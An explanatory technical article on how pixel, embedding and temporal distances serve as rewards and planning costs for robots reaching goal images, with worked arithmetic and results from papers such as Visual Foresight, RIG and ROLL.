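# Pixel, embedding and temporal distances as rewards for reaching visual goals

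## What does a robot need in order to learn from a picture of the goal?

In visual goal reaching, a person sets a robot's task by supplying a picture of the finished result, called the goal image. The robot has to act until its camera view matches that picture. Whether it learns by trial and error or plans ahead, it needs a number for how far the current scene is from the goal. Researchers have measured this distance in three main ways. Pixel distance is the difference in intensity between the two images, summed or averaged over their pixels. Embedding distance is the distance between two vectors, called embeddings, that a neural network (the encoder) produces from the images. Temporal distance is the number of time steps it takes to get from one scene to the other.

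Goal images are appealing because they are so easy to make. Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks*, mention a robot that must lay a rope in a certain shape. A hand-written score for that task would need a detector for rope shapes, whereas anyone can lay the rope out and photograph it. Goal images also work for setting a table and folding a towel. They concede that some tasks can't be specified this way, such as stirring a pot, because no image shows the task completed.

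A robot arm has to move a small block on a table from the near side of a low wall to the far side, where the goal image shows it. The gripper can lift the block over the wall or push it around the open end, but it cannot push the block through the wall. Pixel distance measures how much each pixel in the camera frame differs from the same pixel in the goal image, whether the arm, block or tabletop caused the difference. Embedding distance measures how much the two images differ in the features that the encoder's training preserved, which may not include the position of a small block. Temporal distance measures how many time steps the arm still needs to get the block past the wall and set it down in its goal position.

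### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The learner is called the agent, and here it is the program that drives the arm. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first part of a tutorial on the subject, distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world at one moment, from an observation, which may leave things out. A camera image is an observation. It doesn't show the block's speed, or the block itself when the gripper is in the way. At each time step the agent chooses an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

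After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number. Its aim is the largest possible return, which is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an exercise from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, a robot in a maze earns 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and it shows no improvement in training. This is partly because, without a discount, escaping after ten steps earns the same return as escaping after ten thousand. Either a discount below 1 or a reward of −1 for every step before the escape would give faster escapes a higher return.

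The value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The same chapter illustrates it with golf: if every stroke earns a reward of −1, the value of a position is minus the number of strokes left to the hole. Similarly, if the arm receives a reward of −1 per time step until the block is in place, and there is no discount, the value of a state is minus the expected number of steps remaining, which is the negative of the temporal distance. With a discount, a state exactly d steps from the goal has the value −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ), which still decreases as d grows. Values also obey a one-step relation, the Bellman equation. Without a discount, it means that the expected number of steps from a state is one more than the expected number from the next state.

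A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, so one network can handle many goals. For a robot with a camera, the policy and the value function both take the current image and the goal image as inputs. Training on many goals may help even when only one goal matters. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found that their simulated arm learned faster when the goal varied between attempts than when it stayed fixed.

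### Why an exact match gives no guidance

The obvious reward for a goal image is 1 when the scene matches it and 0 otherwise. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) sets out this reward and describes training on it as "largely devoid of learning signals". An untrained arm moves more or less at random, so it will almost never carry a block past a wall and set it down on one particular spot. Almost every attempt earns 0, whether the arm lifts the block halfway over the wall or never touches it, so an algorithm that compares attempts by their scores has no differences to learn from.

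Andrychowicz and colleagues measured the problem with a toy task. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target row. A row of 40 bits has about a trillion possible states. They argue that a standard algorithm is bound to fail on rows longer than that, because it will never receive any reward other than −1. In their experiments, a standard deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates values) solved the task only up to 13 bits.

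Photographs make the problem worse, because sensor noise alone keeps two frames of the same table from matching in every pixel, so designers allow a tolerance. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) counts an episode as a success once the state s is within a distance δ of the goal g, or d(s, g) ≤ δ. *DISCOVER* (2025) still uses a reward of this kind, giving −1 in every state outside the set that counts as the goal. Even an all-or-nothing reward therefore needs a distance to decide which states count as the goal. In their arm experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues accepted a pushed box within 7 cm of its target and a sliding puck within 20 cm. They could read those positions from the simulator, which a robot with only a camera cannot do.

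Once a distance exists, it can do more than mark success. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form:

R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g))

Here φ and ψ map the state and the goal into a common space, and d measures the distance between them there. A reward based on d is shaped, meaning that it varies before the robot reaches the goal. The simplest such reward, though not the only one, is minus the distance. In the bit-flipping toy problem, minus the squared distance between the two rows of bits is enough to solve the task. This works because the squared distance equals the number of bits that differ, which is also the number of flips still needed, so it is a temporal distance. In other problems, the squared distance seldom matches the number of steps remaining.

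The same idea failed on the simulated table. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several rewards based on the distance between the object and its target, but none of them enabled the arm to learn pushing, sliding, or picking up and placing. They suggest that the shaped reward differed too much from the actual test of success, and that it penalized the clumsy first pushes from which the arm might have learned. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. These rewards used the object's true position, which a camera-based distance can only approximate, so even an accurate distance was not enough. The result is from 2017 and covers simple formulas with one family of algorithms, but it is a good reason not to assume that any sensible distance will work as a reward.

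Relabelling did work in those experiments. After a failed attempt, the algorithm replays the recording as if the place where the object ended up had been the goal, so every attempt succeeds at reaching some goal. With that change, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly from the all-or-nothing reward. This weakens the case for a shaped reward, especially the claim that learning is impossible without one. It is weaker evidence against using distances at all. If the goals are photographs and only an exact match counts, relabelling rewards only the final frame of the recording, and a nearly identical frame from another attempt counts as a failure unless the reward uses a distance with a tolerance. Relabelling also doesn't help a robot that plans its way to the goal instead of training a policy.

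### How a planner uses a distance

A robot that plans toward a goal image relies on a world model, a network that predicts future observations or embeddings from actions. In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), an encoder turns the current image and the goal image into embeddings. The world model then predicts, step by step, the embeddings that a candidate sequence of actions would produce. The planner looks for the sequence that minimizes the squared distance between the last predicted embedding and the goal embedding. The robot carries out only the first few actions of the best sequence before it takes a new image and plans again, because prediction errors accumulate as the model predicts further ahead.

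To find a good action sequence, many recent planners use the cross-entropy method, which *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) credits to Rubinstein (1997). The planner draws a batch of random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each through the world model and scores the result. It keeps the few best-scoring sequences, called elites, and refits the distribution's mean and spread to them. After several rounds, the distribution has narrowed around a plan that scores well, and the robot executes the first part of that plan.

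*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* uses 300 sequences per round, 10 elites and 15 rounds, which makes 4,500 imagined futures for one decision. The planner can use any measure of distance. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) plans for a real robot with the Euclidean distance between embeddings, while *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) steers mobile robots using one minus a similarity score. With any measure, a search that tries thousands of futures and keeps those rated closest to the goal will also find some that the measure wrongly rates as close. The same problem occurs in learning when a learner raises the reward without making the progress it was meant to measure, which is called reward exploitation or, more commonly, reward hacking.

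A learner and a planner can respond differently to the same distance. Suppose that the block rests against the near face of the wall, 6 cm from its goal, and that the reward at each step is minus the distance in centimetres. If the block stays there, the reward is −6 at every step. The detour round the wall takes ten steps, with the block 12 cm from the goal at each of them, and the reward is zero afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the return is −600 for leaving the block and about −115 for the detour, so a learner that has tried both will take the detour. With γ = 0.9, the returns are −60 and about −78, and the best policy is to leave the block against the wall. A planner with a horizon of five steps leaves it there whatever the discount, because it compares only the distances at the fifth step, 6 cm against 12 cm. Adding up rewards over a long future can in principle make up for a misleading distance,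 provided that the learner finds the detour, but a planner with a short horizon has to rely on the distance.

### Three demands on a good distance

The robot first needs a distance that is lowest only at the goal. If another scene scores as low, the agent may stop there. For example, the arm might match its pictured pose exactly while the block is still on the near side of the wall. Some of this difficulty comes from using images. When the gripper hides the block, two different states can produce the same image, and any function of images must give them the same score. A photograph also doesn't show which of its contents the person cares about. Andrychowicz and colleagues allow a goal to fix a single coordinate of the state and leave the rest free, whereas a goal image fixes everything in view, including the arm.

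The distance must also decrease along feasible routes to the goal. Straight-line distance can fail to do this near a wall, where the robot may first have to move away from the goal. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, studied this problem in a simulation where a ball has to reach a goal position in two rooms joined by a doorway. Their planner used the cross-entropy method, with the mean squared difference between embeddings from a pretrained encoder as its cost. To exclude the world model's errors, they also computed the cost directly from images of the ball rendered at every permitted position. The cost was often informative near the goal, but farther away it could favour a similar-looking position on the other side of the wall.

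The planner's results fit that map. It succeeded in 21 of 25 cases when the ball and goal were in the same room, but in only 4 of 23 when the wall blocked the straight line between them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos then refitted the cost function without changing the encoder or the world model. Success rose to 22 of 23 in the blocked cases, and from 54% to 98% over all 50 cases. Fifty cases in one simple layout are a small sample, but since only the cost function changed, the comparison shows that the planner had failed because of its distance measure. Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out that a longer planning horizon would not have been an easy fix, because it enlarges the search and compounds prediction errors.

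Finally, the distance must ignore what doesn't matter to the task. Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues object to the mean squared error between pixels because it can be disturbed by small changes in lighting, a different camera exposure or a distractor (anything visible that changes without mattering to the task). They also object to many learned embeddings, because a network trained to model images in general will pick up whatever is most conspicuous in them. They propose keeping only the aspects of a scene that actions can change. This excludes changes in lighting but not the pose of the robot's arm, which depends on the actions and may not matter to the person who took the picture.

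An exact count of the time steps to the goal would meet the first two demands by definition, because it is zero only at the goal and drops by one at every step along a shortest route. It would not settle the third. A robot arm cannot turn afternoon light into morning light, so the count to a perfect copy of the goal image may well be infinite, and someone still has to decide which differences to ignore. The robot would also have to learn the count from experience. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the minimum action distance as the fewest actions that lead from one state to another, and notes that nobody knows it in advance or can observe it directly where states are continuous or noisy. Pixel distance needs no learning, which makes it the natural first candidate.

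## Why does comparing pixels usually fail, and when does it work?

Pixel distance is usually a squared error. For a camera image x and a goal image g with N pixels each, the summed squared error is

E(x, g) = (x₁ − g₁)² + (x₂ − g₂)² + … + (x_N − g_N)²

and the mean squared error is E divided by N. Both rank scenes in the same order, because N stays the same for a given camera, so the sum will do for an example. Colour images have three values per pixel instead of one, which lengthens the sum without changing the argument.

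### What each change costs

Suppose the camera above the table with the low wall takes greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels (4,096 in all), with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. The arm covers 600 pixels and the block covers 16, in a 4 by 4 square. Both differ from the tabletop in brightness by 0.5.

If the arm is nowhere near its position in the goal image, 600 pixels show arm where the goal image shows table, and another 600 show table where it shows arm. Each of these 1,200 pixels adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the error, for a total of 300. A misplaced block changes 32 pixels and adds 8. If the light brightens slightly and every pixel rises by 0.05, the error grows by 4,096 × 0.0025, or about 10. A lighting change that a person might not notice therefore adds more to the error than leaving the block on the wrong side of the wall, even though the whole task is to get the block to the other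 side.

The block's contribution to the error also gives the robot no guidance unless the block is already close to its goal. When the block is k pixels to one side of its goal, the two squares overlap if k is less than 4, and the error is 2k. At four pixels the error reaches 8, and it stays at 8 whether the block is 5 pixels away or 50. If one pixel covers a centimetre of table, a push toward the goal lowers the error only if the block is within 4 cm of it. Farther away, pushing the block toward the goal earns the same score as pushing it away.

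The arm's contribution to the error rises much more steeply than the block's, and over a longer distance. If the arm is an upright strip 60 pixels tall and 10 wide, moving it one pixel sideways from its goal position changes 120 pixels and adds 30 to the error. An arm one pixel out of place therefore adds almost four times as much as a completely misplaced block, and its contribution keeps rising until the arm is ten pixels off.

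Ebert, Dasari and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Retrying*, gave the missing slope and blur as their two reasons for not using pixel error in a planner that works from predicted video. Video prediction networks tend to smear an object when its future position is uncertain. Suppose the network spreads the block over 8 by 8 pixels at a quarter of its contrast. The error is then 3 if the smear is centred on the goal and 5 if it is far away, compared with 0 and 8 for a sharp prediction. Blur therefore reduces the benefit of a correct push from 8 to 2. A predicted image with no block at all has an error of 4, which is lower than that of a sharp image showing the block far from the goal.

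### Distractors, shadows and a moved camera

Some visible changes harm planning less than their size suggests. If someone moved a mug of 10 by 10 pixels after taking the goal photograph, and it has the same contrast as the block, it adds 50 to the error. As long as the mug is out of the robot's reach, this adds the same 50 to every plan's error and doesn't change their ranking. If the robot can reach the mug, the planner is drawn to pushing it back, which reduces the error by 50, while moving the block reduces it by 8. Even a constant 50 matters when the robot uses the size of the error directly, for example to count an attempt as a success if the error is below some tolerance. A distractor that moves by itself, like a person walking past, makes the reward rise and fall regardless of what the robot does.

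The change in brightness behaves similarly. While objects stay within the picture, it adds about 10 to every plan. If the arm leaves the picture, the shift interacts with the missing 600 pixels and changes the penalty for leaving by 2 × 0.05 × 300 = 30, up or down depending on whether the arm is lighter or darker than the table. This change is again several times the value of the block.

In *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated task in which a robot had to push a flat block off a table without disturbing a distractor, a slender block at the edge. A planner that combined a pixel-level cost with a simple classifier gave similar costs to two predicted videos, although the arm might have hit the slender block in one of them. As a result, the planner chose a poor action. This single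 illustrated case doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

Shadows move with the arm, so they affect the ranking of plans. A faint shadow that darkens 400 pixels by 0.1 adds 8 to the error when it falls in a different place than in the goal image, as much as the block does. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) says that large objects, namely the arm and shadows, dominate pixel error, and that the planner commonly matches the arm's position in the goal image and disregards smaller objects. The paper gives this as a reason for its design and does not measure how much of the error comes from shadows.

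Moving the camera is worse, because the background no longer cancels out. If the camera turns enough to shift the picture by one pixel, a single vertical edge running the full height of the image, such as the side of the table, adds 64 × 0.25 = 16 to the error. A textured tabletop has many such edges. A change in the scene can raise the pixel error in the same way, so a goal photograph is only useful for the camera position it was taken from. Training an embedding on several views of the same moment addresses this more directly than any adjustment to the pixel sum.

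### Taking the arm out of the sum

A robot usually knows where its own arm is. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, used this to separate the robot from the rest of the picture. Sensors in the joints give the arm's pose, and the manufacturer supplies its shape. With a calibrated camera, a program can then work out which pixels the arm covers, which gives a mask. The robot-aware cost is

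C = λ‖r − r_g‖ + ‖w − w_g‖

Here r and r_g are the robot's predicted and goal configurations, such as gripper positions, while w and w_g are the predicted and goal images with the robot's pixels left out. The designer sets λ and can make it zero when the arm's final position doesn't matter.

Hu and colleagues tested the cost separately from prediction errors by letting the planner use the simulator's true dynamics. The goal image showed an object 10 cm from its starting place, with no robot in view, and a push succeeded if the object ended within 1 cm of its goal. Over 100 pushes, the planner succeeded 95% of the time with the robot-aware cost and 16% with the pixel cost. With the pixel cost, it chose actions that moved the arm out of the scene.

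In the worked example, the goal image contains no arm, so an arm anywhere in view adds 600 × 0.25 = 150 to the pixel distance. Withdrawing the arm reduces the distance by 150, while pushing the block into place reduces it by 8. Much of this gap comes from the choice of goal image. A goal image with the arm in a plausible final pose would have worked better with pixel distance, although the planner would then have tended to move the arm to that pose.

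In further tests, they trained the prediction model on one arm and planned with another, or used goal images that showed a person's arm. The two planners in each row of the table differed only in their cost function.

| Test | Pixel cost | Robot-aware cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated push, true dynamics, within 1 cm | 16% | 95% |
| Simulated push, new arm, within 5 cm | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Simulated pick-and-place, new arm, within 2.5 cm | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
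| Real push, new arm, within 5 cm | 0 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Push with a human arm in the goal image | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The pixel cost did much better in another test from the same work, where the robot was the same one that had supplied the training data. An ordinary prediction model with the pixel cost completed 86 of 100 simulated pushes, and the full robot-aware system completed 92. The success rule was lenient. The goal was 10 cm away and anything within 5 cm counted, so a push that went just over half the way would pass. But the pixel cost scored 0 of 20 with the new arm under the same rule, so leniency can't be the whole explanation. The arithmetic suggests that the share of the picture the arm fills and its contrast with the background also matter.

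Masking can cause its own problem when the arm hides an object. If the gripper covers the misplaced block, those 16 pixels are left out of the sum and the block's error falls from 8 to 4, although the block hasn't moved. Hu and colleagues recognized this false minimum but did not find it a problem in practice, because their search was good enough to find the true solution, which has a lower cost. Adding a second camera with a different view also helps. In simulated pick-and-place, it raised the robot-aware planner's successes from 8 to 14 out of 20, while the planner using the pixel cost stayed at 0.

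Masking doesn't restore the missing slope either, because it removes the arm's 300 but leaves the block's constant 8. It probably worked so well here because the pushes were short enough that some of the sampled action sequences would make the object overlap with its goal. *DOCK* (2026) suggests that removing the arm isn't enough in harder cases, though it compares features from pretrained networks instead of pixels. In images without the arm, a planner using plain feature distance solved at most 9 of 21 tasks and left the object 30 cm or more from its goal on average. A planner using a learned cost function centred on the object solved 15.

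### The three costs in visual foresight

Visual foresight is planning with a world model that predicts video. In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert and colleagues describe three cost functions to use instead of pixel error.

The simplest asks the user to click on a point of the object and on the place where that point should go. The prediction network works by moving pixels from earlier frames to new positions, so it can also predict where the chosen pixel will end up. It gives a probability for each location, and the cost is the expected straight-line distance from the pixel to its destination, added up over the predicted time steps:

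c = Σₜ E[‖dₜ − d_g‖]

where dₜ is the pixel's position at step t and d_g is its destination.

They call this the "pixel distance cost", but it measures how far a marked pixel still has to travel across the image, not differences in intensity. A block 30 pixels from its goal costs 30 per time step, and moving it one pixel closer lowers that to 29. The cost therefore falls as the block gets closer, from anywhere in the image, whereas pixel error would stay at 8. It also leaves out the arm, the shadows and any mug that the user didn't click on. Confusingly, Chen and colleagues use the same name for an ordinary intensity difference between predicted frames and the goal image, and credit it to visual foresight.

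This cost depends on the network tracking the marked pixel, which is hard when the arm passes in front of it. An early version of the network built each frame only from the one before, so an object could not reappear once the arm had covered it. A later version could also copy from the first image. Ebert and colleagues compared the two on eight arrangements in which the robot had to push one object without moving another. In images 64 pixels wide, the later version moved the target object an average of 10.6 pixels closer to its goal, compared with 0.83 for the early version. Even when the cost has a good slope, occlusion can ruin a plan by making the predictions wrong.

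A second cost function uses image registration to find the marked point again in each new camera image. A third uses a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a completed task. The classifier was trained on successes and failures from many tasks so that it could adapt to a new task from a few pictures of success. This suits goals that many arrangements satisfy, such as a fork to the right of a plate, wherever the plate and the arm are. To guard against false positives, the planner gives no reward when the probability is below a threshold. This creates a flat region again, because all failures below the threshold get the same score.

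### Registration as a repair

Registration matches points in one image to the corresponding points in another. The planner needs it to locate the object each time it replans, because if it relied on its earlier predictions, errors would build up until it lost track of the object.

In *Robustness via Retrying*, Ebert and colleagues trained a network to produce a flow map, which gives each pixel's displacement between two images. Training needed no labels. They took two frames from the same recording, warped one to match the other using the flow map, and adjusted the network to reduce the remaining difference in intensity, with a penalty for abrupt changes in the map. They started with neighbouring frames and gradually increased the gap to eight steps.

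During a task, the network registers the current image to both the starting image and the goal image, in each of which a person has marked the object. This gives two estimates of where the object is. Early on, the match with the starting image tends to be better, and near the end the match with the goal image. The planner weights each estimate by how closely the colour at the marked point agrees after warping:

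λᵢ = (1/eᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/eⱼ)

where eᵢ is the difference in intensity at that point. Comparing intensities works better here than over the whole image, because it only has to judge a match at one place. It can still fail, for instance when two objects have the same colour and the flow map points to the wrong one.

Registration was tested on real robots with objects that were not in the networks' training data. In 20 pushes averaging 30 cm, it brought the object within about 7.5 cm of its goal in 66% of cases. A standard tracking program succeeded in 45%, and a planner that relied on the prediction network alone succeeded in 20%. In 15 pushes averaging 15 cm, all three succeeded in 83%. So the gain came on the longer pushes, where the robot had to recover from mistakes and try again.

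Registration still relies on a person to mark what matters in the image. Ebert and colleagues considered using the average displacement over the entire flow map as the distance to the goal image, which would require no marks. They rejected the idea because large objects such as the arm would dominate the average, just as they dominate pixel error.

### When pixels are enough

The example also indicates when pixel error should work. The camera and lighting have to match the goal photograph, and little besides the robot should be able to change. It helps if moving the arm to its pose in the photograph completes the task or carries the object along. Older methods of steering a robot by camera fit this description. Some minimize differences in pixel intensity, and they typically assume the robot directly controls everything that has to move.

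Chen and colleagues more recently tested pixel differences on a real robot arm, with 30 trials per task. Their planner adds up the differences between each predicted frame and the goal image. Using only this measure, it turned on a lamp in 60% of trials and grasped a towel in 27%, but it never put a banana in a bowl or wiped up water with a towel. The last two tasks require the robot to fetch something first, but it went straight to the final position. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as effective for tasks with a single sub-goal, such as pressing a button. A vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) also suggested the directions in which to search, so even the successes were not due to pixel differences alone.

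The pixel cost still helped when combined with a second cost, which was based on where the vision-language model located the next object. Without the pixel cost, the system turned on the lamp in 57% of trials and put the banana in the bowl in 47%. The full system, which could use either cost or both, reached 83% and 60% respectively. The margin of error is wide with thirty trials per task, but the full system did better on all four tasks. Pixel error seems useful for the last few centimetres once something else has chosen the right object.

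Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured the two faults from the worked example. In nine simulated tasks with objects, they compared the penalty for moving only the hand by 5 cm with the penalty for leaving only the object off target by the margin that separates success from failure. In raw pixels, the penalty for moving the hand was 6.3 to 35 times as large. Embeddings from several pretrained networks had the same bias, but most had lower ratios, roughly 2 to 14.

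To test for the missing slope, they used simulated mazes. They took pairs of positions next to the robot's current one and checked how often the distance was smaller for the position truly nearer the goal. Guessing would be right half the time. They measured the route to the goal in hops, each no longer than a typical move of five time steps. In one maze, raw pixels and five kinds of embedding were right in 85% to 98% of cases at one hop from the goal, but in only 52% to 65% at six hops. In a larger maze, raw pixels were right in 59% of cases at six hops, and the encoder of a trained LeWorldModel in 57%. These tests ranked recorded images, and the planning runs used embeddings, so there is no success rate for a pixel planner. The results suggest that replacing pixels with an embedding can reduce the arm's share of the distance without making the distance informative any farther from the goal.

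## What does distance in an autoencoder's latent space measure?

An autoencoder learns an embedding by copying images through a bottleneck. Its encoder E compresses an image x into a short vector z, also called a latent, and its decoder D rebuilds the image from z. Training minimizes the reconstruction error

L = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

The autoencoder's training loss is again the summed squared pixel error, here between an image and its reconstruction. Training needs no labels, so a robot can gather the images by moving at random. A few numbers are enough to describe a table with one arm and one block, so an encoder limited to a few numbers may well represent something like the positions of the arm and block. If it does, the distance between two latents will track the distance between those positions.

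### Early autoencoders for control

Lange and Riedmiller's *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2010) used an autoencoder's features to learn policies from synthesized and real images. *From Pixels to Torques* (2015) mentions a related system of theirs that controlled a slot car from raw images. The autoencoder replaced hand-written image processing, but the reward came from the environment.

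Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, came closer to a distance between images. Their bottleneck holds only positions. Each channel c in the encoder's last layer produces a map of how strongly one visual feature is present at each pixel. A softmax turns the map into probabilities s_c(i, j) that add up to 1, and the encoder outputs the average position under those probabilities:

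f_c = Σ (i, j) · s_c(i, j)

The decoder has to rebuild a small greyscale version of the image from these feature points alone. To set a task, Finn and colleagues encoded an image of the target state and defined a cost function on the resulting points and the robot's configuration. If a feature point follows the block, this function has the slope toward the goal that pixel error lacks. They used the method to train a real robot to push a toy block and lift a bag of rice with a spatula, among other tasks.

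### What the variational autoencoder adds

Nothing in the loss of an ordinary autoencoder requires similar scenes to have nearby latents, because a flexible decoder can untangle almost any arrangement. The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise and a charge for information. For each latent coordinate i, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. Training draws z from that bell curve before decoding it, and minimizes

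L = ‖x − D(z)‖² + β · Σᵢ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is zero when the encoder outputs this curve for every image, and z then carries no information about the scene. Any information in z therefore adds to the loss, at a rate set by β, and training keeps it only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds. Because of the noise, the decoder must also produce roughly the right image from any point near μ, so nearby latents come to represent scenes that look alike.

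### The reward in RIG

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, built a reward on this. Their method, RIG, trains a VAE on images from a random policy, 10,000 of them for most tasks, with β = 5 and a cross-entropy loss per pixel in place of the squared error. It then encodes the current scene s and the goal image g, using only the means, and sets

r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

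The policy and the value function take the two latents as inputs. Since a goal is now a vector, the robot can also practise without goal photographs by drawing random latents and trying to reach them. RIG also relabels old experience, using both these random goals and scenes the robot reached later in the same attempt.

Nair and colleagues also considered a Mahalanobis distance, which divides the difference in each coordinate by the encoder's standard deviation:

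d² = Σᵢ (μᵢ − z_g,ᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here z_g is the goal's latent, and μ and σ come from the current scene. This version has a reading in terms of probability. The log of the probability density that the encoder assigns to the goal latent, given the current scene, is

ln q(z_g | s) = −½d² − Σᵢ ln σᵢ + constant

Reducing d therefore makes the goal latent more probable. Minimizing d is strictly equivalent to maximizing that probability only if σ is the same for every scene, because otherwise the ln σᵢ terms also vary.

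In practice, plain Euclidean distance, which ignores σ, worked better. Nair and colleagues suspect that the encoder's very small variances produced very large rewards, which made learning harder. Dividing by σᵢ = 0.02, for example, turns a difference of 1 into 50.

The VAE loss suggests another reason. Suppose that a change of one unit in coordinate i changes the decoded image by a squared error of Jᵢ². Noise in that coordinate then adds about σᵢ²Jᵢ² to the reconstruction error, and the loss is lowest when

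1/σᵢ² = 1 + 2Jᵢ²/β

The Mahalanobis distance therefore gives the most weight to the coordinates that change the most pixels, so a misplaced arm again counts more than a misplaced block. (The formula is for squared error, so it fits RIG's cross-entropy loss only loosely.) The Euclidean distance weights all coordinates equally. The KL term also keeps the latents of the whole training set close to a standard bell curve, so the coordinates in use tend to have a similar spread. A misplaced arm outweighed a misplaced block by 300 to 8 in the pixel sum, but the two can count about equally in the Euclidean latent distance if the block has a coordinate.

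### Two kinds of evidence for latent distance

In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, Nair and colleagues changed only the reward and kept the encoder, inputs and relabelling fixed. Using latent distance as the reward led to faster learning than pixel error and much better results than log-probability. On each of three simulated tasks, it matched or beat both alternatives.

The comparison put pixel error at a slight disadvantage. An imagined goal has no photograph, so the pixel reward compared camera frames with the decoder's rendering of the goal, which lacked any detail missing from the latent. The score also included how close the arm came to its own goal position, so a reward that mostly tracked the arm would still have improved the score somewhat.

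The results on a real robot arm are more striking, but they are weaker evidence about the distance. Nair and colleagues measured by hand where the puck ended up in 15 test runs of each method. With RIG it stopped 4.5 ± 2.5 cm from its goal on average, against 14.9 ± 5.4 cm for a baseline that used hindsight relabelling and pixel error. But the baseline also had no encoder, so its policy had to learn from raw images, and it had no imagined goals for relabelling. Any of these differences could have produced part of the 10 cm gap. The experiment does show that the complete method works on hardware, after about 25,000 time steps of practice and without any measurement of the puck's position during training.

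Nair and colleagues also compared RIG in simulation with two methods that use ordinary autoencoders. They gave Lange and Riedmiller's method a reward its original version lacked, the distance in the autoencoder's latent space, and they report that such distances often failed to produce meaningful behaviour. They also adapted the spatial autoencoder to handle many goals. RIG did substantially better than both, but the comparisons are again between whole methods that differ in several ways.

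### How the pixel problem returns

Distance in a VAE's latent space can only reflect what the latent contains, and that depends on a reconstruction error summed over pixels. In the worked example, with squared error and β = 5, leaving the arm out of the reconstruction gives an error of 600 × 0.25 = 150, while leaving out the block gives 16 × 0.25 = 4. To distinguish 100 equally likely positions of either one, the latent needs a KL divergence of at least ln 100, or about 4.6, which adds 23 to the loss. A well-trained VAE would therefore encode the arm's position but not the block's. It would reconstruct the table without the block and give the same latent wherever the block lies. A block of 10 by 10 pixels would be just large enough to encode, because leaving it out would add 25 to the loss.

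RIG's puck must have been conspicuous enough for the latent to include it, since the robot learned to push it. But even when the latent includes an object, the policy may match only the arm to the goal image. *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) tested Skew-Fit, a similar method that also measures distance in the latent space of a VAE of the whole scene, on simulated pushing around hurdles. When the goal image showed the arm and the puck in different places, the trained policy moved the arm to its pictured position and left the puck where it was. Skew-Fit scored especially badly because the score counted only the puck. The reward depended on both the arm and the puck, and the policy could improve it more easily by aligning the arm, which is quick and reliable, than by moving the puck, which takes a long detour.

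As the policy improves, it reaches scenes that the random policy never produced, and Nair and colleagues note that the encoder may give these scenes arbitrary latents. They therefore keep training the VAE on what the robot sees. This helps, but it also changes the reward for a given scene while the policy is learning from that reward.

The loss also does not include time or actions, so an encoder trained only to reconstruct single images cannot learn about the detour round the wall.

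### Comparing objects instead of scenes

ROLL, a method from Wang and colleagues, removes the robot arm from the image before measuring distance. It learns what the background and the robot look like from 2,000 images of the robot moving in an empty scene. When an object is added, ROLL treats the pixels that belong to neither as the object. A separate VAE encodes only those pixels, and the reward is minus the squared distance between the latents for the current and goal images. The policy still receives a latent of the full scene because it needs to know where the arm is.

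In all five simulated tasks, distance in this object latent space matched the object's true distance from its goal much more closely than distance in the whole-scene latent space did. ROLL learned faster than Skew-Fit and finished closer to the goal in four of the tasks. In the fifth, opening a door, the two methods finished about equally close.

Cutting out the object makes occlusion worse, because a hidden object leaves an empty image. ROLL therefore passes the object latents through a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier frames. Training blanks out part of the object in one frame and penalizes any resulting change in the output. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing 85% of the puck's pixels and checking which position the latent matched best. The average error was about 1 cm, compared with 2.2 cm without the penalty and 3.1 cm without the recurrent network. The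 tests were all in simulation, and the method assumes a background that never changes.

With several objects, a single latent has to describe them all at once. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations*, used a network that splits the scene into objects and gives each one a "what" vector for its appearance and a "where" vector for its position. Their agent, SMORL, works on one object at a time. It finds the object k whose appearance is closest to that of the goal object, and receives

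r = −‖where_k − where_g‖

or a fixed penalty if no object looks similar enough. The appearance vector thus settles which object to measure, and only the position counts as distance.

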